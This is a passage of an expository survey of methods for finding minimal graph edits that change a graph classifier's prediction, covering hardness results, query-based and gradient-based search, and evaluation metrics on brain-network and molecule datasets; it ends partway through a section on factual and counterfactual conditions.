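# Search-based and generative methods for finding minimal graph edits that change a classifier's prediction

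## The task: the fewest graph edits that change a prediction

A graph is a set of nodes and a set of edges, each joining two nodes. Graphs can represent molecules, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, as well as brain networks, where an edge links two regions that tend to be active together, and sentences drawn as linked words. A graph classifier is a trained model that assigns a label to a graph, such as "mutagenic" or "not mutagenic". One way to understand the label is to find the smallest change to the graph that would have changed it. The changed graph is called a counterfactual graph, and the list of changes is called a counterfactual explanation.

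Abrate and Bonchi (2021), in *Counterfactual Graphs for Explainable Classification of Brain Networks*, describe a patient from a public collection of brain scans whom their classifier put in the autism class. Removing one link from the patient's brain network and adding another was enough to move the patient to the "typically developed" class, and those two edits are the whole explanation. Most earlier explanation methods for graph classifiers identify the part of the input on which the prediction most depends, but do not show what would change it. Finding counterfactual edits is a newer problem, and Villia, Gouidis and Trahanias (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks*, still judge it far from solved.

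### From a graph to a label

A computer usually stores a graph of n nodes as an adjacency matrix, an n-by-n table A in which the entry in row i and column j is 1 if an edge joins nodes i and j, and 0 otherwise. A second table holds the features of each node, such as the type of atom. Most of the classifiers are graph neural networks (GNNs), and *Counterfactual Learning on Graphs* (Guo, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) describes the scheme they generally share. Each node starts with its own features as a vector. In every layer, the network combines the vectors of a node's neighbours, for instance by summing them, and uses the result to update the node's own vector. After k layers, a node's vector carries information from nodes up to k steps away. To label the whole graph, the network merges all the node vectors into one, which can also be done by summing, and computes from it a score for each label.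 The label with the highest score is the prediction. Adding or removing an edge changes the neighbours of the two nodes at its ends, and the effect spreads further through the graph with each layer.

### The problem, and a small example

Given a classifier f and an input graph G, the task is to find the graph G′ with the smallest edit distance to G such that f(G′) ≠ f(G). An edit adds or removes one node or edge, or changes one node or edge label. The edit distance is the smallest number of edits that turn G into G′.

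Abrate and Bonchi work with a simple case, in which every graph has the same nodes and only the edges differ. The distance is then the number of edges that appear in only one of the two graphs. This suits brain networks, because a given region is the same region in every patient. Atoms in a molecule have no such fixed identity, so comparing two molecules requires matching their atoms, and the edit distance is the smallest number of edits over all possible matchings. Computing this distance exactly is a hard problem, so *GCFX* (2026), for example, estimates it with a neural network. If a method edits the input step by step, the edits can be counted as they are made.

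A classifier might have two labels, "contains a cycle" and "does not". Suppose the input has nodes 1 to 6 and edges 1-2, 2-3, 1-3, 3-4, 4-5 and 5-6, which form a triangle with a tail. Each of the 15 node pairs allows one single-edge edit, giving six removals and nine additions. Only removing 1-2, 2-3 or 1-3 changes the label, because removing a tail edge leaves the triangle intact and adding an edge cannot destroy a cycle. The smallest edit distance is 1, and three different counterfactual graphs reach it, so the best answer need not be unique.

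Removing 1-3 leaves the path 1-2-3-4-5-6, which is a tree. Adding any one of its ten missing edges would create a cycle, but removing edges never will. Prado-Romero, Prenkaj and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Graph Counterfactual Explanations*, use the same case to criticize methods that can only remove edges, including many early ones, because such methods cannot find a valid answer when given a tree. For their own tests, they wrote a cycle classifier that walks through the graph and checks whether it meets a node again, so its labels are always right. A trained network can be wrong, so its label may change while the triangle is still there.

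Abrate and Bonchi argue that a counterfactual near a real graph will itself be realistic. This is more convincing for brain networks than for molecules. Bechtoldt and Bender (2026), in *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable*, point out that even a small change to a molecule's structure can break the rules of valence, which limit how many bonds an atom can form. Villia and colleagues therefore define a counterfactual as a graph that differs minimally from the input while remaining plausible. These two requirements can conflict, because the nearest graph with a different label may represent a molecule that chemists could not make.

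### Why the smallest edit is hard to find

A set of n nodes has n(n−1)/2 pairs, and each pair either has an edge or does not, so there are 2^(n(n−1)/2) possible graphs. For six nodes that is 32,768, few enough to run the classifier on every one. For 25 nodes, about the size of a typical molecule in the standard datasets, it is about 10^90, and for the 116-region brain networks that Prado-Romero and colleagues tested, it is around 10^2008.

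The search is somewhat easier than these totals suggest, because it can start at the input and work outwards. A 25-node graph has only 300 single-edge edits and 44,850 pairs of edits, but about 331 million sets of four. Villia and colleagues use a bounded search of this kind as a baseline. It tries every combination of up to two removals and two additions until one changes the label. On a graph with 25 nodes and 25 edges, that can take about 12.4 million queries, each a run of the classifier on one graph, and they note that the method does not scale to larger graphs.

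Abrate and Bonchi assume that the explainer knows nothing about f and can only query it, and they conclude that one cannot hope for an exact polynomial-time algorithm. In the worst case, f gives one label to a single graph and the other label to all the rest. Each query then rules out only one candidate, so the explainer may have to query nearly all of them to find that graph.

Knowing the classifier's rule sometimes makes the problem easy. The fewest edges one must remove to clear a graph of cycles is the number of edges minus the number of nodes plus the number of separate pieces. In the example this gives 6 − 6 + 1 = 1, without any search. But the general problem is NP-hard, so nearly all computer scientists believe it has no such shortcut. A fast exact method for it would yield fast methods for a vast class of problems that have resisted them for decades.

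Verma, Medya and colleagues (2023), in *Empowering Counterfactual Reasoning over Graph Neural Networks through Inductivity*, prove this by way of set cover, a classic NP-hard problem. Set cover starts from a list of items and a collection of sets of those items, and asks for the fewest sets that together contain every item. The proof turns any such puzzle into a graph. Each item becomes a node, each set becomes a node, and an edge runs from each set to every item in it. One more node, v, starts without edges. The classifier gives v the label 1 if every item is reachable from v, and 0 otherwise, and the only permitted edits are new edges from v to set nodes. Suppose the sets are {a, b}, {b, c} and {c, d}. Connecting v to {a, b} and {c, d} reaches all four items, and no single edge does. The fewest edits that change v's label are exactly the fewest sets that cover the items, so a fast method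 for the first problem would solve the second. (The edges have to run one way, from set to item. Otherwise a path could go from {a, b} to b, on to {b, c}, and so through everything after a single edit.)

The theorem concerns the label of one node rather than of a whole graph, allows only additions, and uses a hand-made reachability test as the classifier. It rules out a fast method that is exact for every classifier, but how hard the problem is for a particular network trained on molecules remains open.

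Guaranteeing an edit set close to the smallest is also hard. Uriel Feige showed in 1998 that, under a standard assumption, no fast algorithm can guarantee a set cover much smaller than ln n times the smallest, where n is the number of items. This limit carries over to graph edits because the number of added edges in Verma and colleagues' construction equals the number of chosen sets.

In *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) prove a much stronger result for three other kinds of model, all with binary inputs: neural networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units (which output zero for any negative input), additive tree models (which average many decision trees), and k-nearest-neighbour models. A candidate's score is the squared distance between the model's output and the requested output, plus a weighted cost of the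 change. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a score within a factor of 2^p(n) of the lowest possible, for any polynomial p, where n is the size of the model.

Their proof builds a logical formula into the model, which outputs 0 if the input makes the formula true and a huge number if it does not. To get anywhere near the best score for the target 0, an algorithm would have to find an input that makes the formula true, which is NP-hard. In this construction, the hard part is finding any counterfactual at all, and making it smaller adds little to the difficulty. Graph neural networks are not among the three model classes. For them, Artelt and colleagues list only the exact problem as NP-complete, citing Verma and colleagues. They also stress that worst-case hardness does not make explanations useless in practice, and suggest aiming for a counterfactual with reasonable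 properties instead of the closest one.

### Measuring an imperfect answer

Practical methods for trained networks therefore return edits that work, with no promise that they are the fewest, and comparisons rest on several measures.

Validity is the share of input graphs for which a method changes the prediction. Papers also call it correctness or flip rate, and many call the classifier the oracle. Size is the edit distance between the input and the counterfactual graph. The two should be considered together, because averaging size over only the successes makes a method that solves only the easy inputs look better than it is. Verma and colleagues make this criticism of one removal-only method.

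A set of edits is minimal if no smaller subset of it would change the prediction. A minimal set is not always the smallest set that works. Suppose a classifier tests for triangles, and the input consists of two triangles that share an edge. Removing the shared edge destroys both triangles. Removing one outer edge from each also works, and neither removal is enough alone, so this set is minimal even though it uses two edits instead of one. *A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) counts an edit as necessary when undoing it stops the explanation from changing the label. If the label can flip back and forth as edits accumulate, checking edits one at a time can miss a smaller subset that would also change the prediction.

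Sparsity relates the size of the change to the size of the graph, but papers disagree on whether higher or lower is better. Prado-Romero and colleagues divide the distance by the size of the input, so lower is better. Bechtoldt and Bender report the share of edges left unchanged, so higher is better. Removing one edge from the six-edge example gives 5/6 under Bechtoldt and Bender's definition and 1/12 under Prado-Romero and colleagues' definition, if size means nodes plus edges.

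Plausibility is how closely a counterfactual graph resembles graphs that occur in the domain. For molecules, Bechtoldt and Bender measure one part of it as the share of outputs that a chemistry program accepts as obeying valence and bonding rules. Efficiency is measured by running time or by the number of queries, which does not depend on the hardware.

"Fidelity" has several meanings in this literature and is easy to misread. *Counterfactual Explanations for Hypergraph Neural Networks* (2026), which covers graphs whose edges can join more than two nodes, reports four versions. One counts changed predictions, and the other three measure how far the predicted probabilities move. The table compares the counting version with four other uses of the word, and gives the score of a method that changes every label predicted by a two-class classifier that is always right.

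| Source | What "fidelity" measures | Score of that method |
|---|---|---|
| Verma and colleagues | Share of nodes whose label does not change | 0%, the best possible |
| *Counterfactual Explanations for Hypergraph Neural Networks* (counting version) | Share of nodes whose prediction changes | 100%, the best possible |
| Prado-Romero and colleagues | 1 if the classifier labels the input correctly, minus 1 if the counterfactual graph gets the input's true label | 1, the best possible |
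| *A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* | Fall in the classifier's confidence after the edits | Depends on how far confidence falls |
| Bechtoldt and Bender | Share of label changes that also occur in a separately trained imitation of the classifier | Anything from 0 to 1 |

Prado-Romero and colleagues criticise the version in their own survey because it relies on the true label rather than the prediction. If a two-class classifier mislabels the input, a good counterfactual graph scores −1. Bechtoldt and Bender's version instead measures whether an edit reflects a pattern that another model would also pick up or a quirk of one set of weights.

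### Two families under several names

A search method looks for edits separately for each input graph, guided by the classifier's predictions or by its gradients, which indicate how small changes to the input would change the classifier's scores. Given the triangle with a tail, it would try an edit, query the classifier, and repeat until the label became "does not contain a cycle". A generative method first trains a model on many graphs, then uses it to propose counterfactual graphs for new inputs. The model is trained only once, so the computation is amortised, or spread over all later explanations, and whether the training is worthwhile depends on how many explanations are needed.

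The names in the literature do not follow this division. In the taxonomy of Prado-Romero and colleagues, a "search-based" method looks through a dataset for an existing graph that resembles the input and has another label, so it may make no edits. Methods that try edits until the label changes are "heuristic-based". Abrate and Bonchi's algorithms belong to this class, although they are called search-based where the survey describes their experiments. The "learning-based" class contains the generators, but also CF-GNNExplainer, which is a search method because it works out which edges to remove separately for each input. Bechtoldt and Bender come closer to the division by timing, separating heuristic and mask-based methods from generative ones. InduCE, the method of Verma and colleagues, fits neither side neatly because it trains a policy on many nodes in advance, then edits a new input one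 edge at a time and queries the classifier after each step.

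## Search by querying the classifier

The simplest way to find a counterfactual graph is to edit the input graph, run the classifier on the result and check whether the label has changed. Abrate and Bonchi's method for brain networks uses only these steps. The search doesn't use the classifier's weights or gradients, so the classifier can be a neural network, a random forest or a remote service that returns only a label. It also doesn't require training an explainer. In its basic form it needs no graph except the input, which helps where privacy rules make the training data unavailable, a problem Prado-Romero and colleagues point out. Every graph the search returns is a valid counterfactual, because the search accepts a graph only after the classifier has given it a different label. A trained generator can propose a graph that leaves the label unchanged, so its output still has to be checked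 with the classifier.

### Out and back

Abrate and Bonchi search in two phases. The forward phase edits the input graph at random, querying the classifier once after every k edits, until the label changes or the query budget runs out. Before each edit, it chooses with equal probability whether to add or remove an edge. Otherwise nearly all the edits would be additions, since about nine in ten pairs of regions in their brain networks have no edge. The search also keeps a list of edited pairs so that it doesn't add an edge and later remove it.

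The graph reached by random edits is usually much further from the input than necessary, because most of those edits had no bearing on the label. The backward phase therefore undoes edits. It picks k of them at random, reverses them together and queries the classifier. If the label is still the new one, the search keeps the closer graph and raises k by one. If the old label returns, it restores the edits and lowers k by one. Once k is down to 1, any edit that the search fails to undo is removed from the pool of candidates. After the next success, the pool is refilled with all the remaining edits. The phase ends when the pool is empty or the query budget is spent. The current graph always has the new label, so stopping early still gives a valid result, but with more edits than necessary.

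The table shows one possible run with k = 2 on the triangle with a tail, which has edges 1-2, 2-3, 1-3, 3-4, 4-5 and 5-6. The classifier tests for a cycle. The first two queries belong to the forward phase.

| Query | Change | Edits away from the input | Label | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remove 4-5, add 2-6 | 2 | Cycle | Go on |
| 2 | Remove 1-3, remove 5-6 | 4 | No cycle | Start undoing |
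| 3 | Undo the edits to 4-5 and 2-6 | 2 | No cycle | Keep |
| 4 | Undo the edits to 1-3 and 5-6 | 0 | Cycle | Reinstate both |
| 5 | Undo the edit to 1-3 | 1 | Cycle | Reinstate |
| 6 | Undo the edit to 5-6 | 1 | No cycle | Keep |
| 7 | Undo the edit to 1-3 | 0 | Cycle | Reinstate and stop |

The forward phase ended four edits from the input, and the backward phase cut these down to one, the removal of 1-3. (Queries 4 and 7 rebuilt the input itself, whose label the search already had. A more careful program would skip them.)

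Pruning is easy with this classifier. Undoing an addition cannot create a cycle, and neither can restoring a tail edge once the additions are undone. If the forward phase removed several edges of the triangle, the backward phase can restore all but one. Whatever the forward phase did, a backward phase that runs until its pool is empty ends with exactly one edit.

For other classifiers, the search can return more edits than necessary. Suppose the triangle test is applied to two triangles that share an edge, and the forward phase removes one outer edge from each. The search then stops at two edits, although removing the shared edge alone would be enough. It never considers that edit because the backward phase looks only among the edits the forward phase made. An empty pool guarantees only that no single edit can be undone without restoring the original prediction.

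A second variant samples edges using weights computed from a set of labelled graphs, rather than uniformly. The weight of an edge present in the input is the number of graphs with the input's predicted label that contain the edge, minus the number of graphs with the other label that contain it. For a missing edge, the sign is reversed. The search picks each edge with probability proportional to its weight, after replacing zero and negative weights with a tiny constant. Suppose the classifier puts a patient in the autism class, and one edge in the patient's network occurs in 30 autism scans and 10 non-autism scans. Its weight is 20, so the search is twenty times as likely to remove it as an edge with weight 1.

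Abrate and Bonchi use the same weights in the backward phase, where it is less clear why they should help. The edits with the highest weights probably moved the graph into the other class, so undoing them first is likely to restore the original label.

### Results on brain scans

Abrate and Bonchi tested the search on two public collections of functional MRI scans. One covers 101 children under nine, 49 of them with autism, with each brain divided into 116 regions. The other covers 520 people, 190 of them with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), with each brain divided into 190 regions. They trained four classifiers, each of which turns a network into a short list of numbers and uses the list to assign a class. Accuracy on the autism data ranged from 65% to 77%. They allowed the search 2,000 queries per phase, started with k = 5, and averaged five runs per graph.

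The table gives their results for the unweighted search on the autism data, at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the graphs.

| Classifier | Edits, 10th | Edits, 50th | Edits, 90th | Queries, 10th | Queries, 50th | Queries, 90th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoders | 1.6 | 3.8 | 9.2 | 82 | 141 | 275 |
| Contrast Subgraphs | 2 | 9 | 19.8 | 100 | 157 | 276 |
| Graph2Vec | 1.5 | 33.5 | 207 | 112 | 182 | 445 |
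| Sub2Vec | 4 | 134 | 476 | 111 | 300 | 618 |

On the larger ADHD networks, the search needed a median of 44 edits and 406 queries for Contrast Subgraphs.

The same search on the same children returned 4 edits for one classifier and 134 for another. A typical network in this collection has about 656 edges, so 134 edits are too many to make a good explanation. Abrate and Bonchi note that the two classifiers with small distances keep track of which region is which, and the other two do not. They suggest preferring classifiers whose counterfactual graphs are close to the original graphs, because these are easier to interpret. However, a large distance can also mean that the search got stuck. The searches had mostly run out of edits to undo, not queries, since at least nine in ten graphs took fewer than 620 of the 4,000 queries allowed. The results do not show whether a much smaller set of edits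 existed.

For one classifier, Contrast Subgraphs, the authors could compare the search's results with an optimum. This classifier counts a scan's edges inside two sets of brain regions, one densely linked in autism scans and sparsely linked in other scans, and the other with the opposite pattern. The two counts place each scan on a plane, where a straight line separates the classes. The authors took the point where the perpendicular from the scan meets the line as the optimum. The search's counterfactual graphs lay an average of 1.83 edits from this point, so the search used at most 1.83 more edits on average than reaching it would take. The median total was nine edits.

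The reference follows the perpendicular route to the line, which can take up to about a fifth more edits than necessary, depending on the slope. One edit moves a scan one unit along one axis (unless a pair of regions belongs to both sets), so the route with the fewest edits runs parallel to an axis. A linear rule is also an easy test, because each edit shifts the score by the same amount regardless of the other edits, a regularity that graph neural networks lack.

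The authors used the same classifier to check the content of the edits. They collected counterfactual graphs for all the children, counted how often each edge appeared among the edits, and summed the counts by region. The regions with the highest counts were those in the two sets that define the classifier, so in this case at least, the edits recovered a rule that was already known.

Prado-Romero and colleagues later reran both variants on the autism data. The unweighted search changed the label every time and again needed few edits, averaging 9.9 edits and 348 queries. Abrate and Bonchi had found that the weighted variant makes about as many edits with fewer queries, but in the rerun it averaged slightly more of both, with 11.8 edits and 362 queries.

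### Certifying the smallest edit

For an arbitrary classifier, only exhaustive search can prove that a set of edits is the smallest that changes the prediction. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022) call this ball search in *A query-optimal algorithm for finding counterfactuals*. It queries every graph one edit away from the input, then every graph two edits away, and so on. When the label first changes at distance m, the search has already ruled out every closer graph.

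Testing every combination of up to four edge edits on a 25-node graph takes 335,291,425 queries, or nearly four days per molecule at a thousand queries a second.

Proving that an answer is minimal takes far fewer queries when the answer is small. In Abrate and Bonchi's example, an autism patient's network changed class after two edits. A 116-region network has 6,670 pairs, so 6,670 queries would show whether one edit was enough. The median answer for the same classifier has nine edits, and proving it minimal would require ruling out every set of eight, of which there are about 10^26. The bounded baseline of Villia and colleagues gives a weaker assurance because it never tries three removals, so a three-edit answer may still exist when it fails.

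Blanc and colleagues give an algorithm that can use fewer queries than ball search when the classifier is monotone, meaning that adding an edge can move the label in only one direction, as in a test for cycles. Any such classifier is equivalent to some decision tree, which examines one pair of nodes after another and follows a single path to its answer. If one edit is enough to change the label, it must involve a pair examined on the input's path, because editing any other pair leaves the path unchanged. The algorithm uses only queries to work out the parts of the tree near that path, and it ignores the other pairs. The number of queries grows roughly as S^m, where m is the distance to the nearest counterfactual graph and S is the classifier's sensitivity, the largest number of single edits that would each change the label of the same graph. For ball search, the number grows as d^m, where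 d is the number of pairs.

The gain depends on S being small, but S is large for cycles. Adding any missing edge to a tree creates a cycle, so on 25 nodes S is at least 276 out of a possible 300. A trained graph network also need not be monotone. Blanc and colleagues prove that an algorithm whose every query differs from an earlier one by a single edit may need a number of queries proportional to d, even if one edit is enough and S is 1. Abrate and Bonchi avoid this limit by reversing several edits per query, but their method has no guarantee.

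### Looking up a graph that already exists

One can also look for the nearest real graph with another label instead of editing the input. Abrate and Bonchi use this as a baseline. They go through the dataset, skip graphs whose recorded label matches the input's predicted class, and query the classifier only when a graph is closer to the input than the best found so far.

In *Contrastive Graph Neural Network Explanation*, Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2020) give the best argument for lookup. They trained a classifier to tell cliques (groups of nodes all joined to each other) from cycles, using only connected graphs. They then removed one node or edge at a time to see which mattered most. In one graph with a clique, the edge that ranked as most important was outside the clique. Removing it split the graph in two, and the training data had no disconnected graphs. They conclude that explanations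 should draw only on graphs like those in the training data, and that an edit which breaks this rule starts to resemble an adversarial attack, an input built to make a model fail.

Their own method compares the input with the ten most similar graphs of each label and weights the input's nodes accordingly. Of the edges it ranked highest, 88% lay in the true cycle or clique, compared with 62% for removing nodes one at a time. It ranks the parts of a graph but does not produce edits that change the label.

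Lookup, which returns the nearest real graph with the other label, produces large edits. The nearest such scan was about 1,000 edits away in the autism data and 2,250 in the ADHD data, while the two-phase search needed medians of 9 and 44 for the Contrast Subgraphs classifier. Prado-Romero and colleagues found that lookup always changed the label on their three datasets, but on molecules it took 28 edits on average. Those molecules have about 24 atoms and 26 bonds, so 28 edits replace more than half of the molecule. Lookup therefore gives a realistic contrast but little information about which part of the input was responsible for the prediction.

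### Mutating a molecule's string

Molecules allow a compromise between free editing and lookup. *Model agnostic generation of counterfactual explanations for molecules* (Wellawatte, Seshadri and White, 2022) writes each molecule as a SELFIES string, a notation in which every sequence of symbols represents a molecule that obeys the valence rules. The method, MMACE (listed as MACCS by Prado-Romero and colleagues), randomly inserts, deletes or replaces one or two symbols, and repeats this until it has 3,000 variants. It queries the model on all of them and keeps those whose prediction differs from the original molecule's. It then groups these by similarity and returns the closest one from each group, which gives a chemist several distinct answers.

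Because the procedure needs no gradients, training or further data, it could be used unchanged on a random forest that predicts whether a molecule crosses the blood–brain barrier, a recurrent network for solubility and a graph network for activity against HIV. One explanation for the random forest was that a particular molecule would cross the barrier if it lost its carboxylic acid group, which a chemist can assess immediately.

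The method allows at most two mutations because most variants no longer resemble the original after three, and almost none do after five. Changing one symbol can also alter several bonds, so the number of mutations is a poor guide to edit distance.

The other setting is the alphabet of symbols the method can use. When it included every symbol found in the solubility training data, the top answer contained a copper ion, and the method could change the prediction just by giving atoms an electric charge. The alphabet is therefore restricted to nine common elements and one charged form of oxygen. Even then, some answers obey valence rules but contain carbon–sulphur double bonds, which are uncommon in nature. Taking candidates from PubChem, a public database of known molecules, instead guarantees that the compounds exist but gives answers further from the original.

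### One walk for many graphs

All of these methods start a new search for each input. *Global Counterfactual Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (Huang, Kosan and colleagues, 2023) introduces GCFExplainer, which runs a single search for a whole dataset. It looks for a small set of graphs that have the desired label and together cover as many inputs as possible. A graph covers an input if their edit distance, divided by the total number of nodes and edges in the two graphs, is at most a chosen threshold. For two molecules with 25 atoms and 25 bonds each, a threshold of 0.1 allows up to ten edits.

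The search is a random walk on a space called the edit map, in which every point is a graph and neighbouring points differ by one edit. The walk starts at a random input. At each step the algorithm queries the classifier on the neighbours of the current graph and moves to one of them with probability proportional to the product of a score and a visit count. The score rises with the predicted probability of the desired label and with the number of inputs the neighbour covers, especially inputs that the current candidates miss. The visit count is the number of earlier visits to that neighbour, and the algorithm records it only for graphs with the desired label. The walk therefore returns often to high-scoring graphs with the desired label, and these come to represent their region of the map.

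With probability 0.1, the walk jumps back to one of the inputs, most often a poorly covered one. After 50,000 steps, the algorithm takes the most visited counterfactual graphs as candidates and greedily picks ten, each time choosing the one that adds the most coverage. These ten achieve at least 63% of the best coverage possible with any ten of those candidates.

The score uses class probabilities, so GCFExplainer needs a classifier that outputs more than a label. It also makes far more queries than a two-phase search. A 25-atom molecule has several hundred neighbours, so 50,000 steps can require more than ten million predictions if no stored results are reused, although one search covers the whole dataset.

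At the 0.1 threshold, ten of the method's graphs covered 28% of the inputs in NCI1, a collection of molecules tested against cancer, and 37% in Mutagenicity. Ten real graphs chosen by the same greedy rule covered 17% and 29%. The score that guides the walk matters more than the walk itself, since without it coverage of NCI1 fell to 13%, below that of the real graphs. The method still left most inputs without a close counterfactual, so it can summarise a classifier's behaviour but cannot replace a search for each graph.

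Huang and colleagues illustrate the summary with four molecules that their classifier labelled inactive against HIV. Methods that explain one graph at a time removed two bonds from each molecule, in different places. The shared counterfactual graph was within four edits of all four molecules and contained an aldehyde group, a known feature of some HIV drugs.

Fournier and Medya (2025), in *COMRECGC*, argue that inputs that can be edited into the same graph do not necessarily share an explanation, because the edits needed can differ greatly from one input to the next. Their algorithm runs several walks from different inputs at once. One walk leads, and each of the others makes the edit that shifts its graph in the most similar direction, measured in the embedding space of a network trained to estimate edit distance. The algorithm then clusters the shifts to produce a short list of common changes.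 At covering inputs with common changes, it beat the next best method by more than 20% on NCI1 and more than 30% on Mutagenicity.

### Where the searches fail

Prado-Romero and colleagues ran a reimplementation of the two-phase search on 2,039 molecules from a blood–brain barrier dataset. After four hours, the weighted variant had not explained any molecule. The unweighted variant used 315 queries per molecule and returned every input unchanged. Counterfactual graphs were common, since changing 5% of the node pairs at random altered the label in 85% of cases. The search probably failed because both variants assume that every graph has the same nodes. Atoms have no such fixed identity across molecules, so the number of training graphs with a bond between atoms 3 and 7 is uninformative.

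Their synthetic test gave odder results. It used 32-node trees, some with a cycle attached, and the perfect cycle classifier. One added edge gives any tree a cycle, and the graphs average 31.5 edges, so breaking the cycles should seldom take more than one or two removals. The unweighted search changed 96% of the labels but used 57 edits on average. As the triangle example showed, a backward phase that empties its pool cannot end that far from the original graph under this classifier, so either the search stopped early or the implementation departs from the published procedure. The weighted variant took 1,343 queries per graph and succeeded on 59%. These scores are weak evidence against the algorithm, but they show how easily it can give a user a bad answer without warning, since a 57-edit answer changes the label just as a one-edit answer does.

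The search is partly random and can return different edits for the same graph, so Abrate and Bonchi average their results over five runs. A user can also repeat the search, keep the smallest edit, and count which edits recur. For a single patient, Abrate and Bonchi suggest producing about 1,000 counterfactual graphs and ranking edges by how often they appear. The number of queries grows in proportion to the number of runs, reaching about 157,000 at the median query count they report for Contrast Subgraphs.

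Local optima are harder to escape, because more pruning of the same forward path does not help. Restarts give the search other paths, and a better-informed search directs its queries to areas where earlier ones made progress. *CoDy* (2024) does this for dynamic graphs, whose edges appear over time. It explores a tree of edit sets with Monte Carlo tree search, which balances branches that have already shifted the prediction against branches it has hardly tried. It stores results to avoid repeated queries and screens candidates with a fast approximation before confirming them with the classifier. If it finds no edit set that changes the prediction, it returns the set that shifted the prediction furthest. Like GCFExplainer, it needs the classifier's scores, not just its labels.

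Plain edge edits also ignore domain rules such as valence, so Wellawatte and colleagues consider them unusable on molecules. A search can respect such rules if someone codes them into it. GCFExplainer can drop forbidden neighbours from the edit map before the walk reaches them, and string mutation never produces them. A valence check still lets a lot through, however, as the copper ion shows.

In brain networks no rule forbids any edge, but a neuroscientist may learn little from a list of nine scattered links. Abrate, Preti and Bonchi (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Graph Classification Through the Lenses of Density*, therefore search by changing larger structures. One version of their method opens or closes triangles, and another works with maximal cliques, which are groups of mutually connected nodes that no other node can join. They tested both on seven brain datasets and conclude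 that dense groups of regions make more interpretable explanations than single links. In exchange, they accept larger edits, since closing a triangle may take two or three new edges where one would have changed the label.

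## Search guided by the classifier's gradients

Each query measures the effect of one edit, so testing every single-edge edit of a 25-node graph takes 300 queries. If the classifier is a neural network and its weights are available, a search can estimate the effects of all 300 edits at once with one forward and one backward pass. The estimates come from the gradient, which gives the rate at which a score would change if each entry of the adjacency matrix rose or fell slightly. The search uses the gradient to adjust the graph while the weights stay fixed, whereas training uses gradients to adjust the weights while the data stay fixed.

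The difficulty is that gradients describe tiny changes, while an edge is either present or absent.

### A mask over the edges

*CF-GNNExplainer* (Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2021) introduced the procedure that most later methods modify. The procedure explains the label of a single node, so it needs only the part of the graph that can affect that label. The same steps explain the label of a whole graph when applied to the full adjacency matrix.

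The method keeps a table of real numbers, one for each entry of the adjacency matrix A, all starting at 1. A sigmoid function squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1, and rounding at 0.5 turns the result into a mask P of zeros and ones. The candidate graph is P ⊙ A, where ⊙ multiplies the entries in matching positions, so a 0 in the mask deletes an edge and a 1 keeps it. If the classifier gives the candidate a new label, and no earlier success had fewer deletions, the method stores it. The gradient of a loss then shifts the numbers in the table slightly, and the cycle repeats. Lucic and colleagues got the most counterfactuals with 500 repetitions. The loss is

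L = L_pred + β · L_dist

Here L_dist is the number of deleted edges. While the label is unchanged, L_pred is log p, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the original label. Lowering log p pushes the graph towards the decision boundary. Once the label changes, L_pred is 0, so only the distance term remains, and it pulls the mask back towards the input. The search can therefore cross the boundary, turn back and cross again with fewer deletions, much as the two-phase search first overshoots and then undoes edits.

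The weight β penalizes each edit. *Beyond Edge Deletion* (De Sanctis, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2026) derives that, in a version of the problem with fractional edges, an edge changes only if its effect on the prediction term exceeds β. At β = 0.5, the value Lucic and colleagues chose, one deletion has to cut p by about 40%, for example from 0.9 to 0.55. A higher β can leave the search without any counterfactual, and a lower one allows unneeded deletions.

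Lucic and colleagues tested the method on three synthetic graphs, where a node's label depends on whether it belongs to a planted shape such as a six-node cycle. The method changed the predicted label of 79%, 93% and 61% of the nodes, deleting an average of 2.1, 1.5 and 2.4 edges. Random masks changed every predicted label, but on the densest graph they deleted 503 edges per node. For nodes in the planted shapes, at least 94% of the explanations deleted only edges inside the shape.

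Gradient-guided search needs no training set and takes a few hundred steps, each informed by the classifier's response to every edge. De Sanctis and colleagues add that the explanation does not depend on a second model, whose errors could distort it. However, gradient-guided search requires access to the classifier's weights, which the two-phase search does not need.

### A loss that the input itself minimises

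No counterfactual graph can minimise the loss above. Suppose a two-label classifier gives the triangle with a tail a probability of 0.9 for "contains a cycle", and β is 0.5. Both probabilities in the table are invented.

| Candidate | Label | L_pred | β · L_dist | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged input | Cycle (p = 0.9) | −0.11 | 0 | −0.11 |
| Tail edge deleted | Cycle (p = 0.88) | −0.13 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
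| Triangle edge deleted | No cycle | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The correct answer has the highest loss of the three. Setting β to 0 does not help, because a counterfactual then has a loss of 0, while the input still has a lower loss of −0.11. The method works only because it stores the valid graphs it passes along the way. If the path never crosses the decision boundary, the method returns nothing, even when one deletion would be enough.

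XPlore, by De Sanctis and colleagues, uses the same form of loss. They prove that the total change at a solution is at most Δ/β, where Δ is the largest possible fall in the prediction term. The bound limits the size of an edit but does not guarantee a new label, since the unchanged input also satisfies it.

Giorgi, Silvestri and Tolomei (2025), in *COMBINEX*, use a prediction term that largely avoids the problem. It is −log q, where q is the probability of the label the user wants, and it too drops out once the label changes. In the example, q is 0.1 and the unchanged input scores 2.3. If each edit costs 0.5, any counterfactual with four edits or fewer now scores better than the input. (The printed pseudocode switches this term on only after the label has changed, the opposite of what the text describes, so anyone reimplementing the method should follow the text.)

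### Adding a factual condition

Deleting one bond can break a chemical group without showing what the group is. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a molecule that a classifier labels mutagenic because it contains nitrobenzene, a carbon ring with a nitro group attached. A purely counterfactual search picks out three edges, enough to break the nitrobenzene but not to identify it. A factual search, which looks for a part of the graph that keeps the label on its own, finds the nitrobenzene but also includes edges from other rings. The factual condition would also allow it to return the whole molecule.

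Their method, CF², imposes both conditions on one mask M, which here marks the edges that make up the explanation:

- Factual: the classifier gives M ⊙ A the original label.
- Counterfactual: the classifier gives A − M ⊙ A, the graph without those edges, a different label.

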